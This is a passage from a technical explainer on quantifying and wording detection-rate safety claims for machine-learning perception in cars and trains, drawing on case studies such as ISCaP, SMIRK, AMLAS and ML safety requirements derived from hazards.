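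The design could also cause many needless stops, because a false positive from any one of the six channels makes the train brake. The analysis gives no rate for these stops, as it models only situations with an obstacle or with degraded images.

Gleirscher and colleagues also acknowledge a regulatory obstacle. The European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. The errors of a trained network are systematic, so the operator would have to base its case on UL 4600, which allows for them.

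### How correlation reduces the benefit

Independence is one end of a scale. If two detectors each miss a share p of objects, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then the probability that both miss the same object is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

This equals p² when ρ = 0, as in the independent case, and p when ρ = 1, in which case the additional detector adds nothing.

| Correlation | Each detector misses 4% | Each detector misses 0.1% |
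|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 0.20% | 0.0011% |
| 0.25 | 1.1% | 0.025% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 0.060% |

Correlation matters more for good detectors. A correlation of 0.01 makes little difference when each detector misses 4%, but it multiplies the joint misses by 11 when each misses 0.1%.

In the train example, a correlation of 0.25 between the two channels of each module raises the module's miss rate from 0.16% to 1.12%. Even if the three modules still failed independently, the hazard rate would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just above the limit. With a correlation of 0.6, it would be about 12 times the limit.

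*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured such correlations in pairs of neural networks trained to recognise handwritten letters or the contents of small photographs. When both networks learned from the same data, the correlation between their errors on the same images was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Giving the networks different structures or random starting values hardly changed this. Training them on separate data lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs.

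In another experiment, they trained five networks on the letters. Each was wrong about 8% of the time, and all five were wrong on about 4% of letters. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on the same letter roughly three times in a million.

The researchers then tried to train networks to make different mistakes by penalising them for sharing errors. Moderate penalties improved the combined accuracy of a pair by almost one percentage point. Strong penalties brought the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the two networks fell from 91% to about 72%.

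Giving each network a different view worked better. When five networks saw the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. This somewhat supports using cameras, radar and lidar together, because they differ far more than five views of a digit do. Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings do not apply directly to such sensors. The experiments are a good reason not to assume independence, but they do not show how strongly the errors of a car's sensors are correlated.

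### Redundancy as a way to save testing

Gottschalk and colleagues also estimated how much redundancy could reduce the testing needed to show that a car is safer than human drivers, if testers check each detector separately.

From German traffic figures for 2019, they calculated that the average driver covers at least 250 million kilometres per fatal accident caused. In their most favourable scenario, an automated car has to be ten times as safe as that driver, and perception errors may account for half of the remaining risk. This permits 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal perception failures per kilometre. Testing for that rate directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled images, even with only one image for every ten metres of road. Labelling them would cost more than a trillion euros.

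If the car has two independent detectors, each needs a failure rate of only √(2 × 10⁻¹⁰), or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The test then requires 52 million images in total, almost 29,000 times fewer. If the detectors' failures have a correlation of 0.01, it requires 37 billion, only about 40 times fewer.

The saving also depends on the unit of distance. This calculation counts a joint failure whenever both detectors fail within the same kilometre. If it counted one only when both failed within the same ten metres, the calculated saving for independent detectors would be ten times as large, although the detectors would be the same.

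Showing by measurement that two detectors fail independently takes about as much data as testing the whole system. For the full reduction in test data, the correlation between their failures has to be about as small as the failure rate of a single detector, √p, where p is the rate permitted for the pair. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so the test needs roughly z²/p images, where z depends on the confidence level and is about 2 for 95%. Testing the pair directly takes about 3/p images if no failures occur. Engineers can avoid the correlation test if they can argue for independence from how the sensors work.

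### From a missed encounter to harm

A missed encounter does not always cause a crash. In the aircraft example, the pilot may see the sign. On a road, the outcome depends on how often the car meets someone it has to brake for, how much time is left, and whether anyone else reacts.

Suppose a car meets 50 pedestrians an hour, and one in 1,000 steps into its path. The car then has to brake for a pedestrian once every 20 hours. If it detects 99.9% of these people in time, it fails to brake for one every 20,000 hours. If half of the people not detected in time get out of the way, the car hits someone once every 40,000 hours.

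This calculation applies the average detection rate for all pedestrians to those who step into the road, who may be harder to detect than those on the pavement. If many of them emerge from behind parked vans, and the car misses 2% of all those who step into the road, it fails to brake once in 1,000 hours. The overall detection rate would fall by only about 0.002 percentage points, so the carmaker could still claim to detect 99.9% of pedestrians.

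A late detection can also reduce harm without preventing the crash. A car travelling at 40 km/h that can brake at 2.86 m/s² needs about 22 metres to stop. If it detects a stationary car only 15 metres ahead and brakes at once, it hits that car at about 22 km/h. A count of missed encounters treats this collision the same as one at full speed.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, offer a template for connecting perception errors to crashes. They call it ISCaP, the Integration Safety Case for Perception. Engineers first list the situations in which a perception error could cause a crash. They then calculate the risk for each situation:

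crash risk = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the situation arises. The misperception rate is how often the perception system makes a dangerous sequence of errors in that situation, and the crash rate is how often such a sequence ends in a crash. Engineers also have to show that no other sequence of errors could cause a crash in the same situation.

The total risk is the sum of the risks from all listed situations, plus an allowance for unlisted ones. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this allowance on an American catalogue of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% would be the starting point for the allowance, if automated cars crash in similar ways to human drivers.

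The misperception rate is the only factor that depends mainly on the detector. Engineers break it down by conditions such as rain or crowding, weight each condition by how often it occurs, and convert the result to a miss rate per image. They can also work backward, as Pai does, from a limit on crashes to the permitted miss rate.

### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues demonstrated the template with one situation, a car approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h. The moving car's detector, PointPillars, uses lidar and processes ten scans a second. The tracking software drops a detected car only after nine successive misses.

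The measure counts only misses of the car directly ahead, since missing a parked car to one side would not cause this crash. This makes it more relevant than an ordinary detection rate. Feifel and colleagues had a similar aim when they used a 22-metre stopping distance to separate nearby pedestrians from distant ones.

The approaching car normally starts to brake about 35 metres from the stationary car. The researchers used physical calculations and simulation to find the shortest interruption in braking that could cause a crash. In the worst case, the software loses the stationary car when it is 19.65 metres ahead, and the approaching car accelerates. After 0.48 seconds, or 5 missed scans at ten scans a second, even emergency braking is too late. The tracking software tolerates 9 missed scans before it loses the car, so a crash takes at least 14.

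A complete braking manoeuvre takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 scans. If the misses are independent and p is the miss rate per scan, the probability of at least 14 misses is

P(14 or more misses) = Σ C(55, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 14 to 55

The researchers measured p on scans from KITTI that showed a car directly ahead. They counted a scene as crowded if it had more than ten objects within 40 metres. To allow for sampling error, they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for each miss rate and each share of scenes, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

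| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Scans tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Share of scenes, upper bound | 97.3% | 4.3% |

The weighted total is 10⁻⁴, or one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of it, although the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower there. They contribute so much because the sample contains only 67 crowded scans, which leaves a large uncertainty in their miss rate. Testing the same detector on a larger number of crowded scans might therefore lower the bound.

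The bound for crowded scenes may also be too low. The researchers used a normal approximation, which is unreliable for 3 misses in 67 scans. At the same confidence level, the exact binomial bound is about 15% instead of 11%. With the exact bound, the probability of 14 or more misses rises from 0.2% to between 3% and 4%, and the weighted total increases more than tenfold.

Salay and colleagues estimate exposure by assuming a stationary car at every junction and a junction every 500 metres. They also assume that every sequence of 14 or more misses ends in a crash, which is pessimistic because the tracking software can bridge scattered misses. Their final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

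That very small number is a probability per scan. A car that processes 36,000 scans an hour could have up to 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in about 125 hours of driving. The rate is the same if the car approaches 80 junctions an hour and one approach in 10,000 contains a dangerous sequence. The freight train meets only two obstacles a day, so the same failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean one missed obstacle in about 14 years of continuous running.

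Several assumptions behind the bound of one in 125 hours are deliberately pessimistic, so it is not a forecast. But the independence assumption is optimistic. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it suits typical cars but not unusual ones, which the detector may miss in every scan. If the detector never finds 1% of stationary cars, 1% of approaches are dangerous, which is 100 times the calculated share. Those cars would account for only one percentage point of the measured 5.2% miss rate.

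The template allows a different formula for each condition. Salay and colleagues suggest treating errors caused by rain as independent from scan to scan, but not errors caused by a car's poorly reflecting surface, which persist throughout the approach. The case study uses the independent formula for both ordinary and crowded scenes.

The tracking software loses a car only if the detector misses it in nine successive scans. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 6.7%, this would happen in about one approach in a billion. If the software loses cars noticeably more often than that in traffic, the misses almost certainly have a cause that persists from scan to scan. To find out how often the software loses cars, testers need recordings of whole approaches, including approaches to unusual cars.

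## Writing a complete claim and keeping it true

Once testers have recorded whole approaches, the carmaker has to word its claim so that an outsider could repeat the test and get a comparable answer. A complete claim has ten fields:

1. the system version, including the trained network and the camera
2. the objects that count, with the visibility rule
3. the unit, with the rule for a hit
4. the distance or time limit for a useful detection
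5. the confidence threshold, with the false-positive rate at that threshold
6. the conditions, with the frequency of each
7. the measured rate, with its statistical bound
8. the source of the test data
9. the exclusions, with the results for whatever the claim leaves out
10. the result that would refute the claim

### The two claims in full

The supplier claimed that its product "detects 96% of traffic lights at a confidence threshold of 0.5". The complete version below uses the same invented results as before, with 960 of 1,000 lights found and 30 false positives in 4,000 images. The middle column shows which words of the supplier's claim each field replaces.

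| Field | Words replaced | Complete wording |
|---|---|---|
| System version | none | Detector 3.1 with camera K2 |
| Objects | "traffic lights" | Signals for the car's own lane, with every lamp in full view |
| Unit | "detects" | One light in one image. A hit needs an IoU of at least 0.5 and the right colour |
| Distance | none | 10 to 80 metres |
| Threshold | "at a confidence threshold of 0.5" | 0.5, with 0.0075 false positives per image (at most 0.011 at 95% confidence) |
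| Conditions | none | Dry day 60% of lights, dry night 25%, wet day 10%, wet night 5% |
| Rate | "96%" | 960 of 1,000, which supports at least 94.8% at 95% confidence |
| Data source | none | Random images from a year of driving in three German cities, at most one per approach, none used in development |
| Exclusions | none | Partly hidden lights (78 of 120 found). No test in snow |
| Refutation | none | 65 or more misses among 1,000 new lights sampled in the same way |

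The supplier should also publish the results by condition. Suppose the 40 misses were 12 among 600 lights on dry days, 4 among 100 on wet days, 16 among 250 on dry nights and 8 among 50 on wet nights. The miss rate on wet nights is then 16%, four times the overall rate.

The carmaker's claim that its braking system "detects 99.9% of visible pedestrians" needs a larger test. We assume the carmaker planned 7,752 encounters in advance and allowed up to three misses. Passing that test is enough to support a detection rate of at least 99.9% at 95% confidence.

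| Field | Words replaced | Complete wording |
|---|---|---|
| System version | none | Braking software 4.2 with front camera C3 |
| Objects | "visible pedestrians" | Anyone on the road or within 2 metres of it, including wheelchair users, with at least half the body in the camera's line of sight from 70 metres away |
| Unit | "detects" | One encounter. A hit needs three successive images of the person |
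| Distance | none | Before the car is 50 metres away, at up to 60 km/h |
| Threshold | none | 0.35, with at most one lasting false pedestrian in the car's path per 10,000 km at 95% confidence (none in 30,000 km) |
| Conditions | none | Dry day 60% of encounters, lit dry night 20%, wet day 15%, lit wet night 5% |
| Rate | "99.9%" | 7,750 of 7,752, which supports at least 99.9% at 95% confidence |
| Data source | none | Whole encounters drawn at random from a year of driving in two German cities. Labellers did not see the detector's output |
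| Exclusions | "visible" | People who came into view within 70 metres (870 of 900 found within 0.3 seconds). People lit by less than 5 lux at night (230 of 250 found in time) |
| Refutation | none | 14 or more misses in 7,752 new encounters sampled in the same way |

With the excluded people added back, the system failed to find 52 of 8,902 people (0.58%) in the time allowed, almost six times the miss rate the claim permits. The claim is still legitimate because the carmaker fixed the rule in advance and published the other results. From those results, a reader who works on unlit roads can see that the 99.9% does not apply there.

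The refutation limit is much higher than the three misses the carmaker allowed itself. A system with exactly the permitted miss rate of 0.1% would average about eight misses in a test of this size. It would have three or fewer about 5% of the time, and 14 or more about 3% of the time. If a sceptic repeats the test and finds between 4 and 13 misses, the new result on its own neither supports nor refutes the claim.

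### A published example in a simulator

Real claims with most of these fields are hard to find in public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The software, test data and evidence are all open.

SMIRK uses radar to find objects that the car would hit within four seconds. When it finds one, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, an autoencoder, then compresses the part of the image around the detection and reconstructs it. The autoencoder is good at reconstructing objects like those in its training data, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike any of them. SMIRK rejects such objects so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone, for example.

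The team set five limits on the accuracy of this combination, for pedestrians on or close to the road:

- an "accuracy" of at least 93% within 80 metres
- misses in at most 7% of images within 50 metres
- at most 0.1% false positives per image (one in 1,000 images) within 80 metres
- in 99% of five-image sequences, no more than one miss of a pedestrian within 80 metres
- a position error of at most 50 centimetres within 80 metres

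Most of these numbers came from earlier publications. The 93% comes from an example in AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning. The team adapted the limits on sequences and position from the crossing study by Gauerhof and colleagues, and research by its members inspired the limits on misses and false positives. The four-second trigger came from an older pedestrian-detection system, and the team checked it against braking distances. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre limit.

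Borg and colleagues say they validated the 93% target in a feasibility analysis and system tests. They do not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions, so meeting it does not show how often a vehicle using SMIRK would hit someone.

The strict limit on false positives has a clearer justification. In the hazard analysis, the team judged that a driver can usually brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but can do almost nothing when the car brakes for no reason.

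#### The test results

The verification data consisted of 208,884 simulated images. Engineers who had not worked on the detector ran the tests at a confidence threshold of 0.448, which the developers had chosen on other images to meet the false-positive limit. The table compares the detector alone with the detector and filter together:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
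| "Accuracy" within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, but neither version of SMIRK meets every requirement as written. Borg and colleagues conclude that the version with a filter meets them all, but only because they tested the sequences against a looser limit than the one they had written. The requirement allows 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses, the test allowed 3%, and the result was 2.3%. Without the filter, the detector meets the sequence limit but produces twice the permitted number of false positives.

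The team calculated "accuracy" by dividing the number of hits by the number of all images within 80 metres, including 5,880 with no pedestrian, so it is also not a detection rate. Even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. Dividing by only the images with a pedestrian gives a recall of 98.0% for the version with the filter, so the unusual definition made the result look worse than it was.

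The filter removed nearly all the false positives, but it caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres. The verification images show three simulated people: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. None of them appeared in the training data, which showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the additional misses. With the filter, SMIRK missed him in 3.8% of images, compared with 0.13% for the businesswoman. The filter seems to have treated him as an unfamiliar object because of his clothes.

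Wrong rejections may matter more in an encounter than their rate per image suggests, because once the filter rejects an object, the software keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. One wrong rejection at 40 metres could therefore prevent braking for the rest of the approach.

The team also tested whole encounters, in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 25 more with slightly altered speeds and distances. SMIRK started to brake in all 50, but in two of the original 25 it still hit the pedestrian, who had started only 15 to 20 metres away. If the 50 runs were a random sample of independent encounters, they would support a braking rate of at least 94% at 95% confidence. But the team chose the scenarios to cover many combinations of speed, angle and distance, and the construction worker appeared in only four of the original 25.

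#### The operating domain and the missing fields

SMIRK's deliberately narrow ODD covers single-lane rural roads with clear markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The simulator's scenery contains only what the team put there, so the false-positive rate is weak evidence about roads with trees, signs and parked cars. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

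Measured against the ten fields, the SMIRK requirements and results are strong on the system version, the distance, the threshold and the conditions. They lack three things:

- Frequencies. The scenarios form a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances, and the team does not estimate how often each combination would occur.
- A statistical bound. The results are plain percentages of images. Although the number of images is large, they come from fewer than 2,000 simulated scenes and only three people.
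- A rate per encounter, with a result that would refute it. The requirements concern single images and half-second sequences.

### From a hazard to a number

SMIRK's team borrowed most of its limits. Researchers at the University of York have instead tried to derive such limits step by step. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on an American highway. It starts with a conventional requirement that, "when lane markings are visible", the detector must report their positions to the tracking software.

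Unlike an ordinary software component, a neural network cannot satisfy a requirement like this every time, because it will sometimes be wrong. The requirement therefore has to specify how wrong the network is allowed to be, how often and for how long. "Visible" also needs a definition, as it did for pedestrians.

Their replacement is a template with slots for the context, a condition, a metric, its limit, the number of inputs to measure it over, the probability of failure and the confidence. These correspond to the fields for conditions, unit, rate and statistical bound. The template has no slots for the system version, the source of the test data or the result that would refute the claim, so a safety case must record those elsewhere.

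The derivation starts with the whole car, whose probability of leaving its safe area must be less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. A limit for perception follows from this. The probability that the estimated position across the lane is wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 successive frames must be at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The derivation ends with figures that a developer can test, including a recall above 0.910, a precision above 0.995 and an accuracy of at least 0.889.

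Writing out the chain lets a reader check each step, and some steps are weak. To allow for errors that persist from frame to frame, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume exponential growth with a factor of 1.05 over the 143 frames. They report that the error rate must then stay below 0.027, so accuracy must be at least 0.973. But if the probability of failure grows by 5% per frame, it increases about 1,070 times over 143 frames. To end below their limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, it would have to start below about 6 × 10⁻¹³. They leave the full derivation to later work, and it may explain the difference.

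They then lower the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889 because of other protections in the car and the results of offline tests. This permits about four times as many errors, but they do not calculate how much the other protections contribute. This risks adjusting the requirement to fit what the network can achieve.

Another requirement limits the mean squared error of the detected lane positions to "0.66 m", but squared error is measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which is more than the stated 0.66 metres.

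#### Stop signs in two guidance documents

AMLAS, the source of SMIRK's 93%, stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, from the safety requirements of the whole system to the deployment of the trained network, using a stop-sign detector as the example. BSI published nearly the same example in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which is guidance on an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Hawkins also co-wrote the AMLAS and lane-marking papers, so the three documents do not independently confirm one another.

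In the stop-sign example, engineers first decide how many signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this limit by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance to get a limit per sign. The camera's frame rate and the car's decision rule then determine how many images must contain a detection. Neither document gives figures for these steps, but both require the detector to find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of images within 80 metres and to place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.

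This requirement specifies an object, a unit, a distance and a rate. But if the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector that always misses the same one sign in 20 could still meet it, as in Pai's aircraft example. A limit for each approach would prevent this.

The rule on false detections shows how wording can change what a requirement allows. In the AMLAS version, the probability of reporting a nonexistent sign must be below 1% per image. In the BSI version, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where there is none. Hawkins presumably means that the detector must report nothing in more than 99% of such images, but read literally, the rule would allow false reports in 98% of them. Even the clearer AMLAS rule is lenient, since at 30 images a second it allows a false stop sign about every three seconds.

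Both versions then replace the separate requirements with a mAP of at least 0.90, which loses information. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the signs without a single false positive and never finds the other 10%, however low the threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, although it falls short of the required 95%. Both documents call for a check that the mAP limit satisfies the original requirements, and in this example the limit would fail that check. It would be simpler to test the original requirements directly, at the threshold the car will use.

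The conditions in the BSI example include rain and fog at "low", "med" and "high" levels, without millimetres per hour or visibility in metres. The images were taken in Germany with a different camera, although the car will drive in Britain. Hawkins proposes to remove signs not found on British roads and argues that the two cameras perform comparably. Removing those signs makes the data less wrong but adds no British junctions. A complete claim would list the German source, and the safety case would need evidence that the detection rate also holds for the car in Britain.

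AMLAS also recommends filling the final test set with difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This is a good way to find failures, but engineers must reweight the resulting failure rate before using it to estimate the rate on the road.

### The claim as a conditional promise

In a safety case, a claim about perception supports a larger claim about the car. For braking, the carmaker might argue that if the perception system misses at most one person in 1,000, and the brakes and software respond correctly, the risk of hitting someone is below the permitted limit. A template such as ISCaP, described earlier, turns the miss rate into a crash rate.

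The perception team's promise applies only under stated assumptions. In the invented claim, these include a speed of up to 60 km/h, lit streets at night, camera C3 and the stated mixture of weather. Paterson and colleagues point out that a safety argument holds only while its stated context holds. At 80 km/h, the 99.9% becomes irrelevant rather than slightly less reliable, because a detection 50 metres away may come too late.

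Someone therefore has to be responsible for each assumption. A speed limiter can keep the car below 60 km/h, but there must be evidence that the limiter works. A light sensor can identify unlit roads, but it will sometimes be wrong. If nothing in the car enforces an assumption, the carmaker has to show that it will hold or allow for the cases where it does not.

AMLAS draws such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for safety cases. The main box contains the claim that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. Boxes linked to it contain descriptions of the environment, the system and the component, and the assumption that earlier analysis identified the right requirements. Narrower claims appear below the main claim, and the evidence appears below those. When an assumption changes, engineers can follow the links to find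 every claim that depends on it.

#### Recording doubts

A good safety case also records defeaters, which are reasons its claims might be false. A defeater may be a counterexample to the claim, a flaw in the evidence, or a gap between the evidence and the conclusion. Writing defeaters down discourages a team from collecting only favourable evidence and shows an assessor which doubts the team has considered.

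SMIRK's filter provides a useful example. A reviewer could have written, before the tests: "The filter may reject real pedestrians whose clothes differ from those in the training data." The results for the construction worker support this doubt. The team could respond in several ways:

- Add more kinds of clothing to the training data, then test the filter on figures that it has never seen. If the extra misses disappear, the new results answer the doubt.
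- Change the software so that one rejection does not last for the whole approach. This reduces the consequences of a wrong rejection but probably lets more false positives through.
- Narrow the claim to pedestrians dressed like those in the training data. That would be honest but of little use, since a car cannot choose whom it meets.
- Accept the remaining risk, with a written reason and the name of the person who accepted it.

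This doubt concerns a particular group of people, so arguing that the overall miss rate of 3.2% is below the 7% limit would not resolve it.

The invented pedestrian claim has defeaters too. Labellers and detector may have overlooked the same people, which a search of lidar recordings could partly rule out. The 7,752 encounters may include several with the same person on the same street, so testers could recalculate the bound with one encounter per street. The random sample may contain very few reflective jackets, so the carmaker would need a track test like those of Kidd and Spivey to answer a doubt about them.

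### The objection of false precision

An engineer might object that numbers like these look more exact than they are. SMIRK's 93% came from an example in a guidance document, and the York researchers moved a limit from 0.973 to 0.889 by judgement. Directly confirming a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. The engineer might therefore say that the safety argument should depend mainly on a sound development process, with careful hazard analysis, good data, independent tests and expert review.

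The objection is right about some of the numbers. A limit with no link to harm is only a convention, however precisely it is stated. A process can also find problems that no score would reveal. SMIRK's hazard analysis identified needless braking as something a driver cannot control, and a formal inspection of the requirements added the rule that the detector must work for pedestrians of any size and appearance. Shahbeigi and colleagues also warn that probabilities alone cannot deal with systematic failures. If the lane detector always fails on a certain kind of road surface, developers have to find and remove the cause.

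But a good process does not establish how often a system fails. SMIRK's team held a hazard workshop and two formal inspections, gave verification to separate engineers and produced all 34 documents that AMLAS requires. The finished case still gave the sequence limit as 1% in one place and 3% in another. The measured value of 2.3% shows why the difference matters, because it meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. The problem with the construction worker also showed up in the counts, but only because the team had decided to report men, women and children separately, partly out of concern for fairness.

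The process determines what the tests measure, and the numbers show whether the results are good enough. A carmaker can avoid most of the false precision by publishing the bound instead of the raw rate, showing where each limit came from, and marking limits that depend on judgement.

### What ends a claim

A claim applies to the system and conditions in its fields. When one of them changes, the old evidence may no longer support it:

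| Change | What it affects | What the carmaker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network | The miss rate and the meaning of the threshold | Choose the threshold again and repeat the test on fresh data |
| A new camera | What the network receives as input | Record new encounters with that camera and repeat the test |
| A new city | The frequency of each condition, and perhaps the miss rate within it | Recalculate with local frequencies, then test a local sample |
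| A changed threshold | The detection rate and the false-positive rate | Recount from saved scores, then confirm on fresh data |
| A new processor or software library | The network's numerical output | Repeat the test on the hardware that the car will use |

The change of processor is the easiest to overlook. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a network that developers train with one software library and then convert to run on a lighter one in the car. The conversion lowers the precision of the network's weights, which may reduce its performance, so they call for rerunning the tests on the car's hardware.

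The claim may no longer hold in a new city, even if the car is unchanged. Suppose both misses in the invented pedestrian test occurred on wet nights, which accounted for 388 of the encounters. The measured miss rate on wet nights is then 0.52%. In a city where wet nights make up 25% of encounters instead of 5%, the expected overall miss rate is at least 0.25 × 0.52% = 0.13%, which is above the permitted 0.1%.

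A single failure can also reopen the safety case. Suppose a driver reports that the car failed to detect a man in a reflective jacket, and testers reproduce the failure with the same jacket on every pass. The overall detection rate may still be above 99.9%, because few people wear that jacket. But according to Shahbeigi and colleagues, a failure that testers can reproduce during validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, and developers must repeat the safety process. The same reasoning applies to a failure discovered on the road.

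### Monitoring in the field

Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component while it runs, from offline monitoring, which looks for wider changes that could make the requirements themselves unsuitable.

The assumptions are the easiest part of a claim to monitor. A car can record its software version, speed, light level and wiper use, and the carmaker can compare how often each condition occurs with the figures in the claim. If wet nights rise from 5% of encounters to 15%, the change appears in the logs long before anyone has counted enough misses to notice a difference in the miss rate.

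A car can also check whether its images still resemble the training data. When Borg and colleagues gave their autoencoder the whole camera image, it showed promise in detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not pick out an unfamiliar object on the road because the background dominated the image. It worked better when they restricted it to the area around each detection, except for objects within 10 metres. A carmaker might therefore need one monitor for the surroundings and another for individual objects. Both would raise false alarms, and neither would catch the detector's failures in scenes that resemble the training data.

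Misses are the hardest thing to monitor, but several signs can point to them:

- A pedestrian first appears in the car's object list 20 metres ahead, although earlier images show a clear view of the same person.
- The radar or lidar tracks something the size of a person where the camera reports nothing.
- The driver brakes hard when the system has detected no obstacle.

Engineers can review the recordings of such events, but the number of events is not a miss rate, because none of these signs appears when every sensor fails to detect a person and the driver does not react. The carmaker therefore also needs people to label a random sample of encounters from normal use. It can then use a method such as CUBICS to update the estimate for each condition as new results arrive.

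A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate but is slow to reveal a change. Suppose the carmaker labels 646 encounters a month, or 7,752 a year, and withdraws the claim if it finds 14 or more misses in a year. The yearly check will detect the problem about 98% of the time if the true miss rate has risen to 0.3%, three times the limit, but only about two-thirds of the time if it has doubled to 0.2%. In both cases, the cars may have driven for months under a claim that was no longer true. Late detections and disagreements between sensors are less exact signs of a change, but they are much more common, so they can reveal it within days.

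The carmaker should decide in advance what each warning will trigger. Paterson and colleagues suggest switching to another component or mode of operation when a component no longer meets its requirements. For the braking system, a rise in late detections on wet nights might lead to a lower speed limit in those conditions while engineers investigate.

Offline monitoring can show that the original list of hazards was incomplete. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer from tissue images. A new hazard emerged in use, because the system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. Such a sample would have counted as a success in a tally of correct classifications, so the developers had to return to the hazard analysis.
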